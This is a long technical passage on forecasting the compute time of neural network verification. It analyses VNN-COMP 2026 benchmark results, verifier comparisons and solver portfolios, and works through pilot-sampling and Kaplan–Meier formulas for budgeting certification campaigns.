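### Why a large network can be easier than a small one

VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger ViT network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGGNet16 and only 123 of 200 for ViT. The properties explain part of this difference. Some of those for VGGNet16 allow all 150,528 input values to change, but others allow only a single pixel to change, so nearly all the inputs stay fixed. The time limit was also 12 times as long for VGGNet16, averaging 1,200 seconds compared with 100 for ViT.

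The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT networks, kept them small by reducing the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The team then removed every image on which an attack succeeded or a CROWN-style pass proved the property. The 200 instances are a random sample of the rest, so α,β-CROWN's 61.5% success rate applies only to the difficult part of the test set.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, but this result needs caution. ACT solved only 49 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100 and six of 180 on CORA, and the competition report doesn't explain its success on ViT. Because the proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, a tool could have answered "proved" every time without losing a point. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

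The lattice networks in TLL have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, built them from many small computation paths and stacked these into fully connected layers so that more tools could read the networks. Most of the resulting weights are zero, so the parameter count greatly overstates the work of verification. α,β-CROWN and SobolBox both solved all 32 instances. SobolBox samples the inputs and searches for extreme outputs. With two inputs, sampling covers the region well enough to guess the right answer. SobolBox's developer acknowledges that its "proved" verdicts are unsound, but the competition awards the same points for a correct guess as for a proof.

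SAT ReLU uses the kind of construction behind the NP-hardness result. Each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula with 2 to 100 variables, and half of the 100 formulas have a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. Two others, NNV and N2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 properties. An encoding that is hard in the worst case can therefore produce easy instances, at least at this size. (Ordinary SAT solvers also handle random formulas with 100 variables very quickly.)

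### Running times follow size even less closely

The competition's results for individual instances provide median times for ten benchmarks. These medians cover only the runs that α,β-CROWN solved and exclude its start-up time of 5.6 seconds.

| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | Median time (s), approximate |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 13 |
| Cersyve | 4k | 0.6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13k | 1.4 |
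| LinearizeNN | 203k | 2.1 |
| Collins RUL | 262k | 1.0 |
| Dist Shift | 855k | 0.4 |
| CORA | 1.1M | 0.3 |
| MalBeWare | 1.5M | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8M | 19 |
| MetaRoom | 7.4M | under 1 |

The rank correlation between size and median time is about −0.3, so larger networks tended to have slightly shorter times, but ten benchmarks are too few to conclude much from the sign. CORA's median is short because most of its solved instances have counterexamples, which usually took less than a third of a second to find.

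Verification times can also vary widely within a benchmark. On MalBeWare, the median was 0.3 seconds, but one proof took 35 seconds. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the other runs would have been too low by a factor of more than 100 on that instance if they had used the median as their estimate.

Another problem is that a fixed stage in α,β-CROWN's procedure probably accounts for most of the time it took on many CIFAR-100 proofs. On one of the two networks, dozens of its proofs took between 18.6 and 19.4 seconds. It took about 19 seconds on both instance 45, which PyRAT proved in 4.6 seconds, and instance 48, which PyRAT failed to solve within the limit. The rules give no points for speed, so a team has little reason to shorten such a stage if the run still meets the limit.

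### How much a simple tool can solve

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits an instance, so its results help show how much of the competition needs no search. It ran on the machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances (46%), with 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The table compares SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks. For example, "38 of 47" means that SuperSimple found 38 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 47.

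| Benchmark | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 662 of 662 | 161 of 418 |
| CORA | 126 of 127 | 21 of 25 |
| MalBeWare | 29 of 29 | 120 of 121 |
| Dist Shift | 8 of 8 | 53 of 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 of 47 | 54 of 139 |
| ReluSplitter | 24 of 24 | 28 of 96 |
| NN4Sys | 0 of 0 | 26 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 68 of 71 | 0 of 266 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 of 45 | 11 of 14 |

The 46% includes eight benchmarks, containing 558 instances, on which SuperSimple has no results. The organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's table if it timed out on every instance, so a missing entry may mean that the tool failed on everything or that it never ran. On the other 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 55% of the instances.

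SafeNLP supplied 823 of the 1,551 solved instances. Without it, SuperSimple's share of the whole track drops to 32%. A user whose workload resembles MalBeWare could expect attacks and simple bounds to solve nearly every instance, but on NN4Sys they would solve about one in eight.

Counterexamples and proofs also need separate estimates. On the 16 benchmarks where it has results, SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. More than half of the shortfall in counterexamples comes from SoundnessBench, whose proposers hid them from the kind of attack SuperSimple uses. So if a user expects many properties to be false, a large part of the workload is likely to take little compute. If most are true, the size of that part depends much more on how tight the bounds are.

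SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but the proposers had already removed the images that CROWN could prove. An ordinary test set would include those images, so SuperSimple's share underestimates how often simple bounds would succeed on the same networks.

All 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect results came from SAT ReLU. It lost 2,100 points for them, against the 650 it earned there for 65 correct answers, and its score for the benchmark was zero. The organisers count missing counterexamples together with wrong verdicts, so some of the 14 may not have been false proofs. Leaving out SAT ReLU hardly changes the share of instances SuperSimple solved, which stays at 55%. But for certification, even a single false proof is more serious than many timeouts. A user can check a counterexample by running the network once, while checking a proof generally takes a second verifier or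 a proof certificate.

### Why competition results mislead a forecaster

Filtering has the most obvious effect on the timeout rate. Suppose a verifier attempts 1,000 test images. An attack refutes 150, one bounding pass proves 700, and the verifier solves 90 of the remaining 150 and times out on 60, for a timeout rate of 6%. If a proposer keeps only those last 150 images, the same verifier on the same network has a timeout rate of 40%. Multiplying that 40% by the share of images the filter kept, here 15%, gives the 6% rate for the full test set. Without that share, a reader cannot use the published rate to forecast the rate for the full set.

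Filters differ between benchmarks, so no single correction works for all of them. For ViT, the proposers removed instances that were easy to prove or had known counterexamples. For CIFAR-100, they removed the easy proofs but kept some images with counterexamples, about 18% of the total. The instances in Challenging Certified Training were chosen partly by measured running time. SafeNLP is closer to an ordinary workload, because its 1,080 instances were selected at random.

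Proposers also choose how large a region the verifier must cover. For ML4ACOPF, which checks predictions about power grids, they adjusted the perturbation and the allowed error according to whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. MetaRoom has convolutional networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but some of its properties allow the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 MetaRoom instances. If proposers give larger networks smaller regions so that the tools can verify them, size will look less important than it is. The correlation of 0.31 therefore doesn't show what would happen if a user enlarged a network and kept the same region.

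Time limits mostly follow from the six-hour rule. ACAS Xu's 186 instances get 116 seconds each, which is six hours divided by 186, and SafeNLP's 1,080 instances get 20 seconds each for the same reason. CORA's limit is 30 seconds because its proposers wanted to encourage fast verification. Given five minutes, α,β-CROWN might solve many of the 28 CORA instances it left unsolved, so its 84% on CORA is not comparable with the 100% on VGGNet16.

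The share solved also counts both proofs and counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of both the CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign benchmarks. Most of its CIFAR-100 answers were proofs, but all 36 of its traffic-sign answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. The 80% is therefore no guide for a user who needs robustness certificates for a network like the traffic-sign ones.

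Some of VNN-COMP's rules make it easier than an ordinary verification campaign. Tool teams vote on the proposed benchmarks, and in 2026 a benchmark entered the regular track only if at least half of the teams wanted it scored. Teams have good reason to vote for benchmarks their own tools can handle, so unusual architectures may be underrepresented.

Teams can also tune their tools to each benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that participants chose their settings before the organisers released the final test sets. This makes it harder to tune a tool to particular instances, as do the scripts that many benchmark proposers supply to generate new instances from a random seed. But teams can still study the networks beforehand, so a first-time user with default settings may solve fewer instances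 than the competition results suggest, even on the same network.

These effects can make competition results too optimistic or too pessimistic, and we can't say in general which. The results are most useful for finding a benchmark that resembles the planned campaign in its network, input region and time limit, and for seeing which tools can handle it at all. On LSNC-ReLU, for instance, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties, which is useful to know when planning to verify a similar controller.

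The organisers publish the networks, properties and result files, so the transfer test suggested earlier for learned predictors could be run on all 24 benchmarks, holding out one at a time. The time limit would have to be a feature, and the score should count proofs and counterexamples separately. Even then, the model would learn too little about easy instances from the filtered benchmarks.

### Comparing one year with another

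Many benchmarks return each year, but the selection changes, so totals from different years can't be compared to measure progress. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones for 2025, with the extended track holding benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted for. The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. VGGNet16, ML4ACOPF and ReluSplitter moved from the extended track in 2025 to the regular track in 2026.

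A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The current CIFAR-100 benchmark has only two of the four networks from the 2022 version, so a change in the number of problems solved might reflect the missing networks rather than better tools.

The points for each answer and the three types of machine were the same in 2025 and 2026, but the rules for counterexamples became stricter. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated the property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could sometimes prove the original property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.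 This mainly affects instances that are extremely close to the point where the property fails.

Individual tools changed too. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so a faster time would partly reflect the hardware. NeuralSAT is an exception, because its team submitted the same version for the same type of machine in both years. On benchmarks with unchanged networks and time limits, any large change in the share of instances it solved would have to come mostly from the new instances or the rules. Subtracting that change from other tools' gains would give a rough estimate of how much those tools had improved.

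## How the forecast changes with the verifier, its settings and its age

Running time depends on the verifier as well as the instance. The table gives times in seconds for three ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 competition, from the results of Ladner and colleagues. All four verifiers proved all three properties.

| Instance | PyRAT | nnenum | Bright | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 98.3 |
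| 17 | 1.9 | 77.5 | 17.4 | 35.0 |
| 53 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 98.5 | 34.6 |

The hardest of the three instances was instance 0 for NNV, instance 17 for nnenum and instance 53 for Bright. Instance 0 was the easiest for nnenum, and PyRAT took about two seconds on each. A faster machine would shorten all of a tool's times, but that wouldn't explain why different instances are hard for different tools.

Some verification times barely depend on the instance. SobolBox took between 65 and 69 seconds on each of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, probably because it spends a fixed amount of time on sampling. On the same 45 instances, nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds.

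### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

In a study first published in 2024, König compared eight complete verifiers on 41 digit classifiers and 38 classifiers of small colour photographs, with 100 images for each. Five of the verifiers run on CPUs and three on GPUs, and each had an hour per instance. The study took about one GPU year and 16 CPU years. König left the tools at their default settings, as a first-time user might, whereas competition teams tune theirs.

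The number of instances a verifier solves doesn't show whether other verifiers could have solved the same ones. König therefore also calculated each verifier's marginal contribution. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves, the marginal contribution of verifier v is

s(V) − s(V without v).

Marginal contribution can undervalue similar tools. Suppose verifiers A and B solve the same 80 instances and C solves 10 others. Removing either A or B loses no instances because the other still solves all 80, so A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, while C's is 10.

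The Shapley value corrects this by adding the verifiers one at a time and averaging the number of additional instances each one solves over all possible orders. A adds 80 instances when it joins before B and none when it joins after, so its value is 40. B's value is also 40, and C's is 10. The values always add up to the number of instances the whole set solves, which is 90 here.

The next table covers the five processor-based verifiers at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 instances for each type of image.

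| Verifier | Digits solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Photographs solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| All five | 1,913 | – | – | 972 | – | – |

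On the digits, BaBSB solved only a fifth as many instances as VeriNet, but removing BaBSB would weaken the set of verifiers more than removing VeriNet would. nnenum came a close second on the digits and last on the photographs.

Software limits explain much of this pattern. Each of the five tools returned an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 photograph instances, mostly because of the network's structure or for undefined reasons. Neurify failed on 1,000 digit instances, mainly because it could not read their image format. nnenum ran out of memory on 746 digit instances with a limit of 3 gigabytes. With 30 gigabytes it no longer ran out, but it timed out on 667 instances, so the extra memory let it finish only 79 more.

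The GPU tools also ranked differently on digits and photographs. α,β-CROWN solved the most digit instances, 2,247, while BaDNB, part of the Oval framework, solved 1,188. On photographs, BaDNB solved the most, 2,332, while α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. About 96% of the photograph instances that any GPU tool solved had counterexamples, so BaDNB's lead there is weak evidence about which tool is better at proofs.

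The relative contribution of each verifier also depends on the perturbation size. At ε = 0.012, Marabou accounted for 19% of the five tools' combined marginal contribution on digits. Over nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04, it accounted for 44%, because it solved more of the large-perturbation instances that the other tools could not solve.

A user can exploit these differences, for a small gain, by running two verifiers on each instance for half an hour each instead of one verifier for an hour. On digits, nnenum and VeriNet together solved 1,817 instances this way, 1% more than the 1,799 that VeriNet solved alone. On photographs, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 5% more than the 915 that Neurify solved alone.

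### One solver with many settings

Changing a verifier's settings can affect its running time as much as switching to another verifier. König studied two verifiers that use the commercial solver Gurobi, MIPVerify (by Tjeng and colleagues) and Venus, and selected 62 Gurobi parameters that affect the solver's speed. One combination of settings was 500 times faster than the default on one instance but timed out on another that the default solved.

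No single combination clearly improved the average, and Kareem had tried and failed to predict the best one for each image. König instead used a parallel portfolio, which runs several combinations on the same instance at once and stops them all when one finishes.

Suppose setting A takes 5 seconds on one instance and 2,500 on a second, while setting B takes 2,500 seconds on the first and 5 on the second. Setting A alone needs 2,505 seconds for both instances. A portfolio that runs A and B in parallel on two cores, stopping when either finishes, takes 5 seconds per instance, or 20 CPU seconds in total. But if both settings take 100 seconds on an instance, the portfolio uses 200 CPU seconds where one setting alone would use 100. A portfolio of k settings saves CPU time on an instance only if the fastest setting needs less than 1/k of the time the user's usual setting would take.

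König built the portfolios with a program called Hydra, which adds one setting at a time. For each instance, Hydra scores a candidate by its own time or the existing portfolio's time, whichever is shorter, so a candidate isn't penalized for instances where it is slower. The search took 192 hours per portfolio, plus time for validation.

The scores in the table below are average CPU times in seconds, with each timeout counted as ten times the limit. The averages exclude instances that neither the portfolio nor any default version solved. The limit was 38,400 CPU seconds for MIPVerify and 14,400 for Venus. SDP-MLP-A is the 500-neuron digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues found slowest to verify, and mnistnet is another digit classifier.

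| Verifier and benchmark | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | Score, default | Score, portfolio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, SDP-MLP-A, default on 32 cores | 21.3% | 15.0% | 39,772 | 8,478 | 4.7 |
| MIPVerify, SDP-MLP-A, default on 1 core | 17.7% | 15.0% | 20,117 | 8,478 | 2.4 |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2,969 | 1,844 | 1.6 |
| Venus, SDP-MLP-A | 9.8% | 6.1% | 6,534 | 636 | 10.3 |
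| Venus, mnistnet | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1,975 | 272 | 7.3 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1,314 | 443 | 3.0 |

König describes the ratios of 4.7 and 10.3 as average reductions in CPU time, but they are too optimistic for budgeting. On SDP-MLP-A, Venus with default settings timed out on 379 instances that the portfolio solved, and the tenfold penalty on these makes up 89% of the default's score. Counting each timeout at its actual limit gives averages of about 1,310 CPU seconds for the default and 429 for the portfolio, a ratio of 3.1. Both versions timed out on another 597 instances, which the score leaves out. With those included, the portfolio reduces the total for all 10,000 images from roughly 5,800 CPU hours to 3,500, a saving of 40%. The roughly 2,300 hours saved far exceed the 192 hours of searching, but on a few hundred images the search could take more time than it saves.

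### How ACAS Xu became easy

ACAS Xu is a good test of how forecasts age because its 45 networks have stayed the same since the first attempts to verify them, which took up to several days per instance. The table compares the share of instances solved by older and newer tools, though the sets of properties differ slightly between studies.

| Verifier | Limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, as tested by Bunel and colleagues | 2 hours | 79.3% |
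| Best method of Bunel and colleagues | 1 hour | 98.4% |
| MIPVerify, as tested by König | 38,400 CPU seconds | under 20% |
| Venus with a portfolio, as tested by König | 14,400 CPU seconds | 98.8% |
| SuperSimple, 2026 | 116 seconds | 49.5% |
| nnenum, 2026 | 116 seconds | 98.4% |
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, 2026 | 116 seconds | 100% |

Three tools now solve all 186 instances with less than a sixtieth of the time Reluplex had. A forecast based on Reluplex or MIPVerify would be badly wrong today, although MIPVerify did well on digit classifiers.

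Better algorithms are only part of the explanation, because the three leading tools also ran on GPUs and developers have had years to tune their tools to these networks. A perfect result on the old properties doesn't guarantee one on new properties. The 2026 competition had a new benchmark, Isomorphic ACAS Xu, with 50 instances and about 100 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, but PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38.

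Forecasts can go out of date just as quickly when the same verifier is updated. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team states that its new framework can cut total running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes an add-on for α,β-CROWN that uses extra bounding passes to find logical connections between neurons. On image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, the add-on proved more properties and lowered the average time on all four benchmarks. The extra passes took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time.

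### A verifier written in two months

A competitive new verifier can appear within months. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known methods, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes and integer programming, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that the team describes as "maybe new".

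Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances to α,β-CROWN's 3,164. nnenum, an older verifier that Wehbe and Bak also work on, came eleventh. Vibecheck was slower than α,β-CROWN on most of the ACAS Xu instances with published times, typically taking about four seconds instead of two. It also found fewer counterexamples on the traffic-sign benchmark, 22 to α,β-CROWN's 36.

The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but the competition can miss false proofs. A user who needs certificates should test a new verifier on instances with known answers before relying on its speed.

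### Hardware and start-up time

No single factor converts verification times from one machine to another. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. An instance with a million subproblems benefits greatly, while one with only five leaves most of the GPU idle.

More processor cores don't always help either. König gave MIPVerify 38,400 CPU seconds per instance, either as 1,200 seconds on 32 cores or as 38,400 seconds on one. The single core left fewer instances unsolved, as the first two rows of the portfolio table show. Giving each instance its own core was therefore more efficient for a large batch, though each answer could take much longer.

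Faster hardware also does little to reduce the time spent on timeouts. On the colour-photograph network where 307 timeouts took 51.2 of 51.7 GPU hours, a machine twice as fast would save only about 15 minutes if it still timed out on all 307. A larger saving would come from solving some of them within the time limit.

Price matters as well as speed. König compared two rented Amazon machines, one with a GPU at $2.176 an hour and one without at $0.0464, a ratio of 46.9. Dividing the GPU tools' one-hour limit by that ratio left them 77 seconds per instance. BaDNB still solved 1,171 digit instances, only 17 fewer than in a full hour. GPU tools remained the most cost-efficient in many comparisons. But Marabou had the largest marginal contribution on digits across all nine perturbation sizes, which was still a reason to include a processor-based tool. König warns that the prices are for machines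 similar to those used in the experiments, not the same ones.

Start-up time can change which verifier is faster on easy instances. On ACAS Xu instance 8, PyRAT and nnenum both took 1.1 seconds by the competition's measure, which subtracts start-up time. Adding it back gives 8.6 seconds for PyRAT and 2.0 for nnenum. On instance 17, PyRAT would still finish more than a minute sooner with start-up time included.

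### Numerical precision

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations can also change the result. With 64-bit numbers rounded down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

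Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that differences in precision or order of operations can invalidate a guarantee. They built networks that detect these differences and change their predictions in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested failed to give valid bounds for these networks as deployed, even when its bounds were valid for the exact network. Because the networks were deliberate attacks, the results don't show how often ordinary rounding would change an answer.

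Users who need a guarantee for the deployed program need a separate time forecast. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the deployed program requires significantly more computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* states that existing neural network verifiers cannot provide this guarantee.

Switching an ordinary verifier from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers also changes its running time. Each number takes twice the memory, so only about half as many subproblems fit in a batch, and many GPUs are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that its results account for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they entered it in the competition on a GPU machine. Its competition times may therefore underestimate the running time for a user who needs results that account for rounding.

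### Dating and qualifying a forecast

A forecast should identify the exact version of the verifier, because a small change can matter a great deal. For example, a last-minute bug in a tool called Agate produced invalid counterexamples throughout the 2026 competition, and its developer has since fixed it. Ladner and colleagues list the exact code version of most tools for this reason. A useful record might read:

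> In December 2026, α,β-CROWN ran with default settings and 32-bit numbers on one A10G GPU, and the code version was recorded. On a random sample of 200 images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image, it proved 150, refuted 32 and timed out on 18. The mean time was 41 seconds, including start-up.

The solved instances in such a record remain useful over time, unless they rest on a proof from a version later found to be unsound. As long as the old version still runs on the same machine, a user can expect to solve them again in about the same time, and a newer tool may be faster. Timeouts become less useful, because each shows only that one version failed within one limit.

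It therefore makes sense to rerun a small fixed set of instances, including some that timed out, whenever the verifier, settings or hardware change. Ladner and colleagues have published the competition's evaluation platform, so users can run the submitted tools on their own server. If the easy instances speed up but the timeouts remain, the old estimate of total running time may still be nearly right. If many of the timeouts disappear, the user needs a new forecast.

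## Budgeting a certification campaign

Before a certification campaign starts, somebody has to say how many GPU hours it will take. The best basis for that number is a random sample of full runs on the network in question, with the intended verifier, settings and machine. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the properties, the inputs they apply to, and the share the verifier has to prove.
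2. Run an attack and one bounding pass on every instance, and set aside the ones they settle.
3. Draw a random pilot from the undecided instances and run the verifier on it in full.
4. Estimate from the pilot how many instances will time out and how long the others will take.
5. Choose a cutoff, then add a reserve for sampling error and repeats.

### Properties and coverage

Verifying different kinds of property on the same network can take very different amounts of time. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft part has left. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to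 20%. The rest require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in given ranges. A budget should include a separate pilot and line item for each kind.

Most campaigns check a small region around each input on a list, which leaves everything between those regions unchecked. If a network has only a few input variables with known limits, the verifier can cover the whole input space instead. Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace describes one such method, which repeatedly partitions that space. Nobody knows beforehand how many pieces the method will need, so the pilot should run it on randomly chosen large pieces and follow each through all its later splits.

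The share of images that must be proved robust determines how much verification is necessary. On the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 from the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% of 10,000 images robust and left 14.33% undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the true share of robust images lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The network already meets a 60% requirement and would fail a 75% requirement even if every undecided image were robust, so neither case requires more verification. To meet a 70% requirement, the verifier would still have to prove at least 972 of the 1,433 undecided images robust.

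A smaller campaign may be enough if the requirement concerns images in general rather than these particular 10,000. With 1,000 random images, α,β-CROWN would have needed about a tenth of the time. The estimated range for the robust share, including sampling error, would have been roughly 57% to 77%, not much wider than the range from the full set. Most of the uncertainty comes from timeouts, and testing more images doesn't reduce that part.

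### A pilot of 200 images

Suppose a user skips the screening in step 2 and draws n images at random from all N. If a share p of the pilot times out at cutoff C, then

estimated time spent on timeouts = N × p × C

standard error = N × C × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and about two thirds of random pilots give an estimate within one standard error of the true value. For the wide network, N × C is ten million seconds, or 2,778 hours. The 1,433 timeouts took 398 hours. For a pilot of n = 200, the standard error is 2,778 × √(0.1433 × 0.8567/200), or 69 hours.

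The table applies the same formula to all six networks in the benchmark, whose 2,994 timeouts took about 832 hours in total.

| Network | Hours spent on timeouts | Timeouts expected in a pilot of 200 | Standard error (hours) | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 398 | 28.7 | 69 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 183 | 13.2 | 49 | 27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 111 | 8.0 | 39 | 35% |
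| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 66 | 4.7 | 30 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 37 | 2.7 | 23 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 37 | 2.6 | 22 | 61% |

The pilot works fairly well for the first network but fails for the last two, where only 1.3% of the images time out. Each timeout in the pilot represents 50 in the campaign, or 14 hours, so the estimate can only be a multiple of 14 hours. About 7% of pilots would contain no timeouts and give an estimate of zero.

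A pilot without timeouts still gives an upper limit on the timeout rate. If the true rate were 3/n for a pilot of size n, which is 1.5% here, only about one pilot in 20 would contain no timeouts. The user can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1.5%, but that still allows up to 150 timeouts and 42 hours.

To estimate the time with a relative error of r, the pilot needs about

n = (1 − p)/(p × r²)

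images. For an error of 20%, that is about 150 images at a timeout rate of 14.33% and nearly 1,900 at 1.32%. Rare timeouts are therefore expensive to measure precisely, though they also contribute less to the bill.

A campaign that covers several networks is easier to forecast as a whole, because the errors partly cancel. With a separate pilot of 200 for each of the six networks, the standard error is about 102 hours, or 12% of the 832-hour total.

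### Screening first

Running an attack and a bounding pass before the pilot makes it more informative, because they remove instances that would have added little beyond quick results. The competition report doesn't give the number of images that a bounding pass leaves undecided on these networks. Suppose the pass leaves 3,000 on the wide network at 2/255, including all 1,433 that eventually time out. Nearly half of a pilot drawn from those 3,000 would time out, and the standard error would fall from 69 hours to 28. On the wide network at 8/255, if screening left 2,000 images, a pilot of 200 would contain about 13 timeouts instead of 2.6, and the standard error would fall from 22 hours to 9.

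The formula for the whole campaign is

total time = N × a + U × m,

where a is the average time for the attack and bounding pass, U is the number of undecided instances, and m is the pilot's average running time, with each timeout counted at the cutoff. If s is the standard deviation of the pilot's running times, the standard error of the total is

(U × s/√n) × √(1 − n/U).

The last factor corrects for the pilot being part of the campaign. If the pilot includes every undecided instance, the factor is zero because nothing remains to estimate.

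Here is a complete example for the wide network at 2/255, in which the screening and pilot results are invented. The network classifies 8,537 images correctly, and screening takes two seconds for each, or 4.7 hours. In a pilot of 200 from the 3,000 undecided images, 96 time out at 1,000 seconds. The other 104 take 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 120. The pilot average is

(96 × 1,000 + 104 × 60)/200 = 511 seconds,

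so the undecided images should take about 426 hours and the whole campaign about 431. The standard error is 27 hours. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a budget of 476 hours, which the campaign should exceed only about one time in 20.

The pilot takes 28 hours, but its results count towards the campaign as long as the verifier and settings stay the same. The pilot has to be a random sample. The first 200 files in a folder may all come from one class, and a pilot made up of the competition's 60 certified-training instances would give a timeout rate of 30% because the organisers selected them by difficulty rather than at random.

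If the lower bounds from screening vary widely, the user can group the undecided instances by bound and draw a random pilot from each group. The estimated total is the sum of U × m over the groups. This estimate remains valid even if the bound is a poor predictor, because the choice within each group is random.

### Runs that stop at different times

When every pilot run has the same cutoff, counting is enough. In practice, a machine may crash, or a cloud provider may take back a discounted machine before the run ends. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses such runs for as long as they lasted. It estimates S(t), the share of instances still unsolved after t seconds, as

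S(t) = the product of (1 − d/k) over all times up to t at which a run was solved,

where d is the number of runs solved at that moment and k is the number still running just before it.

Suppose the verifier solves three of a pilot's ten runs, after 20, 50 and 200 seconds. At 300 seconds the provider takes back two machines, interrupting their runs. The verifier solves one more run at 600 seconds, and the last four time out at 1,000. S, the estimated probability that a run is still unsolved, is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after the first three solutions. Only five runs remain at 600 seconds, so the fourth solution lowers S to 0.7 × 4/5 = 0.56. Counting the two interrupted runs as timeouts would give 0.6, and dropping them would give 0.5.

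The average running time with cutoff C is the area under S from 0 to C. For C = 1,000, this is

20 × 1 + 30 × 0.9 + 150 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.56 = 671 seconds,

and this number takes the place of m in the formula for the whole campaign. Ten runs are far too few for a real budget, but the arithmetic is the same for 200.

The estimator assumes that the reason for stopping a run has nothing to do with how much longer it would have taken. This is usually true when a machine is reclaimed, but not when a run exhausts its memory, because large searches use more memory and also tend to take longer. The early-stopping method of Kaulen and colleagues also violates the assumption, because it deliberately stops the runs that look hardest. It can save a great deal of time in the main campaign, but the pilot should run without it.

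### Choosing the cutoff

A pilot with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds also shows how much computing time any shorter cutoff would have used. Raising the cutoff from A to B adds the area under S between A and B to the average running time and solves a further S(A) − S(B) of the undecided instances. Dividing the added time by this added fraction gives the computing time per additional answer.

In the ten-run example, raising the cutoff from 100 to 300 seconds adds 150 seconds per instance and solves another 10% of the instances, so each extra answer takes 25 minutes. Raising it to 1,000 seconds adds another 434 seconds per instance and solves another 14%, or 52 minutes per extra answer. The user has to decide whether more answers justify the extra time. They don't if the verifier has already proved the required share of instances, for example 61% when 60% is required.

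It can be sensible to run every instance with a short cutoff first, and return to the unsolved ones only if the results don't settle whether the requirement is met. Unless the verifier can resume a stopped run, the second round repeats the work already done on those instances. A first round at 100 seconds would add 40 hours for the 1,433 images that later time out at 1,000 seconds.

### Why the pilot says nothing about a much longer cutoff

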